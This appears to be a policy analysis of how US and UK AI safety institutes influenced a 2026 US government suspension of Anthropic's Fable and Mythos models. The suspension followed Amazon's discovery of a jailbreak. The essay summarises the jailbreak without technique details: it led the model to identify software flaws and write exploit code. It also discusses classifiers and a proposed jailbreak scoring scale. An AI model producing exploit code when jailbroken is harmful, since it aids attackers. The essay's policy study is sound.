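On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Soon after 5pm, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get permission before any foreign national used either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

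Transformer reported that the US centre's apparent test of the model a few days earlier had little effect on the decision. Those who struggled over the decision had access to the president, and included Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, apparently held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

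Participants gave different reasons for the order. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to the company denied to Axios that it had refused. Others blamed poor personal relations. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. If that was the main worry, an institute could not have settled it by testing Fable's safeguards, however quickly it finished.

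The technical case was also disputed. Amazon's method had led Fable to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Some outside experts told CyberScoop that nobody had shown a way to reach the model's most dangerous abilities. But Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release widely without safeguards, so officials had good reason to take a weakness in those safeguards seriously.

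The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic says the US centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

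The centre may therefore have had more influence on lifting the restrictions than on imposing them. Officials now had more than two weeks and a question testers could answer, namely whether the new safeguards worked. But Transformer attributes the reopening to pressure from Bessent and Wiles, so the tests may only have supported a decision senior officials already wanted.

The administration soon intervened again. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government approved. According to Transformer, the centre again had little involvement when officials delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

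### What slow work could have added

In June, the administration considered a jailbreak a security threat, while Anthropic considered it a minor flaw. No scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was had yet been agreed.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on added ability.

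An institute could have written such a scale a year earlier, with a public consultation and several drafts. Officials could then have scored Amazon's report within hours. They might have ignored the result, especially if they were really worried about China, but a document written slowly and finished in advance would probably have helped them more than another fast test. This is a serious objection to the argument that speed gives an institute influence, because an institute that moves all its staff to urgent testing may have nothing ready when officials make a decision in a day.

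### Why Britain made more use of its findings

British authorities used their institute's findings more openly than American officials did, but their decision was easier. Ministers and Ofcom issued warnings that had few downsides for the government and gave no company a reason to object. American officials were deciding whether to withdraw a leading American company's product from a very large number of customers. There is no example yet of a British government acting on an institute finding when doing so would be expensive or unpopular.

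The UK institute didn't influence the American decision either. It had several times the US centre's money and staff and had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

Amazon's finding, by contrast, led to action within about a day. Jassy's access to senior officials is a better explanation for this than the speed or rigour of Amazon's testing. Speed can't be the reason, because both governments had tested the safeguards before launch, and greater rigour is unlikely to be, given the thousands of hours that others had spent. The content of the finding must also have mattered, because a newly discovered hole in a safeguard puts pressure on officials to respond, whereas a report that the safeguards are strong gives them no reason to act.

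Closeness to decision-makers seems to be the strongest alternative to speed as an explanation for influence, although being in the same department is not enough, since the US centre belonged to the department that issued the order. In April Jade Leung was working for both the UK institute and the prime minister, and ministers used the institute's findings two days after publication. Leung's role with the prime minister may have helped, but the institute was also part of Kendall's department, so a letter from Kendall did not depend on that role.

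Access to models explains part of the British result. The Star reported that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. Without that access, it would have had nothing to tell ministers. But the US centre had access too, so access can't explain why one government listened more to its institute than the other did.

More funding mainly pays for more tests. With a larger budget, the US centre might have found the jailbreak before Amazon did, and the centre's director might then have spoken to Bessent by phone instead. But the extra money would not have changed which officials the White House listened to. Greater funding probably gives the UK institute more influence with developers, because they learn more from a team that has time to look for several weaknesses.

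Legal power had the clearest effect in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", yet Anthropic obeyed it within hours. But the power belonged to Lutnick, not the centre. Ofcom's letter shows how an institute can benefit from a regulator's powers, provided the regulator wants its advice.

Judging by what some developers told CFG, a reputation for rigour seems to matter more to them than to politicians in a crisis. The US centre also has a strong reputation, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington, but this did not give it much say over Fable.

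An institute without enough speed or access will miss the decision. If its findings arrive in time, finishing a few days earlier probably adds little influence unless someone with authority wants the answer. It is hard to rank the other explanations with confidence because there are too few cases, and in Britain nearly all of these factors favoured the institute at the same time.

### The US centre's changing influence inside NIST

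Comparing the US centre at different times removes some of the differences between countries. It has been part of NIST throughout, but its public output and influence have varied widely. The commerce secretary publicly praised its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, but nine months later the centre had to pause its public reports and had little part in the decision on Fable.

NIST's procedures stayed much the same, so they can't explain such quick changes. The centre's speed can't explain them either, since it seems to have improved while the centre was losing influence over American releases.

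The most likely cause is that the subject had become more important. When few people in the White House cared about model testing, a small technical centre could do much of it undisturbed. After Mythos, the treasury secretary, the chief of staff and the security agencies all wanted a say. In June, Budd asked for the NSA and the centre to work together, which would let the centre keep a role without competing with much larger agencies.

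If this explanation is right, a technical institute can lose influence as AI models become more capable, even though its work becomes more useful. The UK institute has so far kept its influence at home, perhaps because British ministers have fewer rival agencies that can test a frontier model. But in September 2026 it lost access to new American models at the White House's request, which faster testing would not have prevented.

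After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power and staff to help with testing. It did not specify which agencies these would include. The US centre's influence on the next release may therefore depend less on its speed than on whether the administration includes it among those partners.
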